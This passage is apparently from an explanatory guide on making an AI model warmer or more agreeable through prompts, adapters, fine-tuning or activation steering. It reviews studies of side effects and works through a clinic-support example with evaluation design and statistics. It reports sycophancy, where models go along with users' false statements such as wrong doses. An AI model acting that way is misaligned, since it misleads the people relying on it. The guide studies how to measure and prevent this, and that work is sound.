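The adapter had by far the largest effect on agreeableness in both models. Steering, which was tested only on Gemma, had the smallest effect and did the most damage, lowering Gemma's MMLU score by 45 points. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Unless Gemma started above 70%, steering left it doing worse than guessing.

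That result may reflect the particular vector used more than steering in general. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, a steering vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy score from 3.6 to 63.9 out of 100 and lowered its MMLU score by only one point. The researchers considered only settings that kept the text reasonably coherent.

The comparison by Handa and colleagues has other limits. They ran each test once, with 350 MMLU questions and 53 GAIA tasks, so the 9-point gain on GAIA amounts to about five tasks. The steering vectors used examples of high and low agreeableness, while the other two methods used only examples of high agreeableness. They also switched the trait on for every test question, so they couldn't measure leakage.

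The classifier is another reason for caution. A 0.97 rise in agreeableness means the original model scored 0.03 or less, yet assistants usually score high on other measures of agreeableness. The classifier and the adapters' training data came from the same earlier study, so the classifier may have partly measured how closely a reply resembled that data.

### Newer and larger comparisons

Prompts did well in a broader test by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They applied 23 methods to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, then measured how clearly the replies expressed a given concept and averaged eleven side effects, such as losses in fluency, knowledge and safety. No steering method made the replies express the concepts more strongly than the better of two kinds of prompt without causing larger side effects.

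The table shows some of the results for the smaller model. Both measures use a scale from 0 to 2. The other languages were Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in the concept (English) | Loss of relevance (English) | Loss of relevance (other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| One template for all concepts | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
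| Adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Simple steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The carefully written prompt worked better than the template on all three measures, so the clinic company should try several prompts before concluding that prompting is too weak. The side effects tended to be worse outside English, so a company with Spanish-speaking customers would miss them if it tested only in English. But the concepts came from text, code and mathematics, and personality traits may behave differently.

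A team can't assume that a small training set will have a stronger effect than a prompt. Hunter and colleagues' study of 24 traits included Nemotron-3-Super-120B, the largest model in any of these comparisons. A system prompt made it more agreeable, but fine-tuning on 50 examples didn't raise agreeableness enough to meet the study's threshold for success. The same was true of Qwen3.5-9B, where eight examples in the prompt also fell short. More training examples might have helped with these two models. Fine-tuning did work on Qwen's base version, perhaps because it hadn't already learned to be an agreeable assistant.

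Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, asked people to read conversations between two speakers played by Llama-3-8B and pick the speaker who showed more of a given trait. People chose correctly 78.5% of the time with steering and 73.3% with prompting, but they rated the steered conversations 20.2 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 74.4 for the prompted ones. The researchers' own method, which trains both an artificial prompt and an adapter, came close to combining the two advantages, with 78.7% correct choices and a naturalness rating of 67.8.

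Training has a clearer advantage when users try to break the persona. *Open Character Training* gave three models 11 personas and then told them to stop role-playing and respond naturally. Models given the persona in a prompt often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the persona well in two of the three models, and fine-tuning was the most reliable on average. A company with a branded character might want that persistence, but it could be a nuisance in the clinic's support chat, where a nurse who asks for a plain answer should get one.

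### Five questions to ask first

1. Is the scope a feature, a user or a kind of request? The team should write down the rule along with some awkward cases, such as a question about a dose in the support chat.
2. Can software identify the scope? This is easy for a feature or an account. For a kind of request, such as a message from someone in distress, the team has to measure how often the classifier or the trained model gets it wrong.
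3. Can the team change the model's activations or weights? A company that rents a closed model may be limited to prompts and the provider's fine-tuning service.
4. How strong and lasting does the trait have to be? A prompt may be enough for slightly warmer replies in short chats. If the manner has to last through long conversations, an adapter is worth testing.
5. How quickly must the team be able to undo the change? If it needs to do so within minutes, it should avoid changing the shared weights.

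The clinic company wants moderately warmer replies in one feature that its software can already identify, and the support manager wants to be able to turn them off the same day. A system prompt suits these needs. If the prompt is too weak, the company could try an adapter that loads only for the support chat. Training the shared model to recognise when to be agreeable makes more sense when no simple rule can define the scope.

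### What to test

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, ran a test that a company could copy on a smaller scale. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and scored the replies for 67 behaviours. Their 96 prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and questions about a document. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect.

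They used several settings because a behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear. A request to fix some code reveals little about how a model comforts people. Hunter and colleagues first used their judge model to discard replies that contained no evidence about the trait. Ong and colleagues combined the results from all six settings, but the clinic company should keep the results for each feature separate, as Zhao and colleagues did with their training and test prompts, because an average could hide a leak.

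The company should score warmth, agreement with false statements, refusals and accuracy, plus a trait or two that it doesn't expect to change. A general knowledge test such as MMLU can't replace these scores. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, a direct edit to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's sycophancy score from 3.6 to 94.6, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.3 to 68.2.

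The company also cannot safely replace the test with another model's predictions of the side effects. Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the spillover that Hunter and colleagues measured after fine-tuning.

If the company fine-tunes, it also needs a control, which is a copy of the model trained in the same way on ordinary replies. Hunter and colleagues trained three such copies of each model, and in Qwen3.5-9B the neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. *Open Character Training* shows that a result can mislead without a comparison. Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA fell by 7.3 points after training on a loving persona, but it also fell by 6.8 points after training on a persona that tells people hard truths, so affection may not explain the first drop.

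The control's replies should be plain versions of the agreeable replies, similar in subject and length, rather than replies written to be average on every trait. For a steering vector, the control can be a random direction. In tests by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical side effect.

Ordinary requests won't reveal every problem, so the test should include harder ones.

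| Test messages | Problem they could reveal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests in every feature | The new manner has leaked |
| Requests in other features that resemble the training examples | A familiar cue brings the manner back |
| Messages from upset users, users with false beliefs, and users with both | Warmth has turned into agreement |
| The same questions late in a long conversation | The manner, or a safeguard, has faded |
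| All of the above with the change switched off | Some of the change remains |

For the last row, the company should first start new conversations with the change switched off. If the scores don't return to their original levels, the software may still be applying the change, or something else in the system may have changed. The company should then continue some old support conversations, also with the change off, to see whether the earlier replies lead the model to keep responding in the same manner.

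### A worked example

Suppose the clinic company fine-tunes its shared model to be agreeable when the support prompt is present. It also trains a neutral control on plain versions of the same conversations. The numbers are invented for illustration. Warmth is scored from 0 to 100, and "errors accepted" is the percentage of users' false statements that the model goes along with.

| Measure and feature | Original | Neutral control | Agreeable model |
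|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, support chat | 50 | 52 | 82 |
| Warmth, coding help | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| Warmth, medicines | 45 | 47 | 59 |
| Warmth, manual search | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Errors accepted, support chat | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Errors accepted, coding help | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Errors accepted, medicines | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| Errors accepted, manual search | 5% | 7% | 8% |

To estimate leakage, the company subtracts the control's warmth from the agreeable model's. The difference is 30 points in the support chat and 4, 12 and 2 points in the other three features. Those three average 6 points, so about a fifth of the intended change leaked (6 ÷ 30). In the medicines feature, two fifths leaked (12 ÷ 30).

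The spillover from warmth to accuracy is more serious. In the support chat, the model's rate of accepting errors is 12 percentage points higher than the original's. The control accounts for 3 of those points, so the other 9 probably come from the agreeable examples. In the medicines feature, the rate is 8 points higher, and 2 of those points also appear in the control.

To decide whether to release the new model, the company should compare it with the original, because users experience the whole change, whatever its cause. The medicines feature now accepts three times as many errors, so the company shouldn't release this version. Comparing the new model with the control is more useful for deciding what to fix. Most of the harm came with the agreeable examples, so the company should add examples of warm corrections.

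Moving the same training into an adapter for the support chat would bring the medicines feature back to accepting 4% of errors, but the support chat would still accept about 18%. Suppose the company tests a system prompt on the original model and gets a warmth score of 70 in the support chat, with 8% of errors accepted. The prompt provides 20 of the 32 extra points of warmth and raises the share of errors accepted by 2 points instead of 12. It also has no direct effect on the other features. The company should choose the prompt and have its software send questions about doses to the medicines feature.

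The team should set its limits before it sees the scores. Otherwise, if it likes the warmer assistant, it could easily decide afterwards that 8% is acceptable.

### How many test messages are enough?

Small tests can't reliably detect changes like these. If the company uses n different messages for each version of the model, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates is roughly

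1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For the rise from 4% to 12% in the medicines feature, 100 messages give a margin of about 7 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 1 to 15 points. With 400 messages, the range narrows to between 4 and 12. Giving both versions the same messages usually narrows it further.

Writing new prompts helps more than generating more answers to the same prompt, because each prompt covers only one situation. Ong and colleagues had 20 answers to each of 96 prompts for every behaviour they steered, but they based their margins of error on the prompts rather than the individual answers.

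Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the model accepts none of 300 wrong doses, the true rate could still be about 1%.

Making many comparisons creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If a team tests five traits in four features and nothing has changed, about one of the 20 comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Ong and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. For wrong doses, the company might accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real problem. If it fine-tunes, it should also train more than one copy of the model, since two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

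### When the judge is wrong

Most of these scores come from another language model acting as a judge, and such models make mistakes. In the study by Cho and colleagues, three AI judges gave the prompted conversations an average of 39.4 for naturalness, while people gave them 74.4. People also rated the researchers' own method as less natural than prompting, the reverse of the AI judges' ranking.

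A second AI judge is a useful check, but both judges may make the same mistake. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between their two judges and compared the scores with human ratings only in spot checks. Judges can also favour whichever reply they see first. *Open Character Training* dealt with this by showing each pair of replies in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that stayed the same.

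Suppose a judge catches 90% of the replies that accept an error but also wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. If the true rate is 5%, the judge will flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of replies. People can label a sample of replies to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and the company can then work backwards:

true rate = (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 5%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using human labels to correct for judge error, which also affects the margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when a judge was badly biased, uncorrected 90% ranges never contained the true value.

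In a before-and-after test, the judge may make different mistakes on the two versions of the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for both. If warm wording makes errors harder to notice, the judge might catch only 60% of them in the agreeable model's replies. If the true share of replies with errors had risen from 5% to 15%, the judge would flag 17.5% of replies. The correction for the original model would then give an estimate of about 9%, so a rise of 10 points would look like a rise of about 4.

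People should therefore label replies from both versions without knowing which version produced each one. A random sample may not be enough. If 5% of replies accept an error, a sample of 200 would contain only about ten such replies, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. The clinic company could add replies that it knows accept a wrong dose, including some with a very kind tone.
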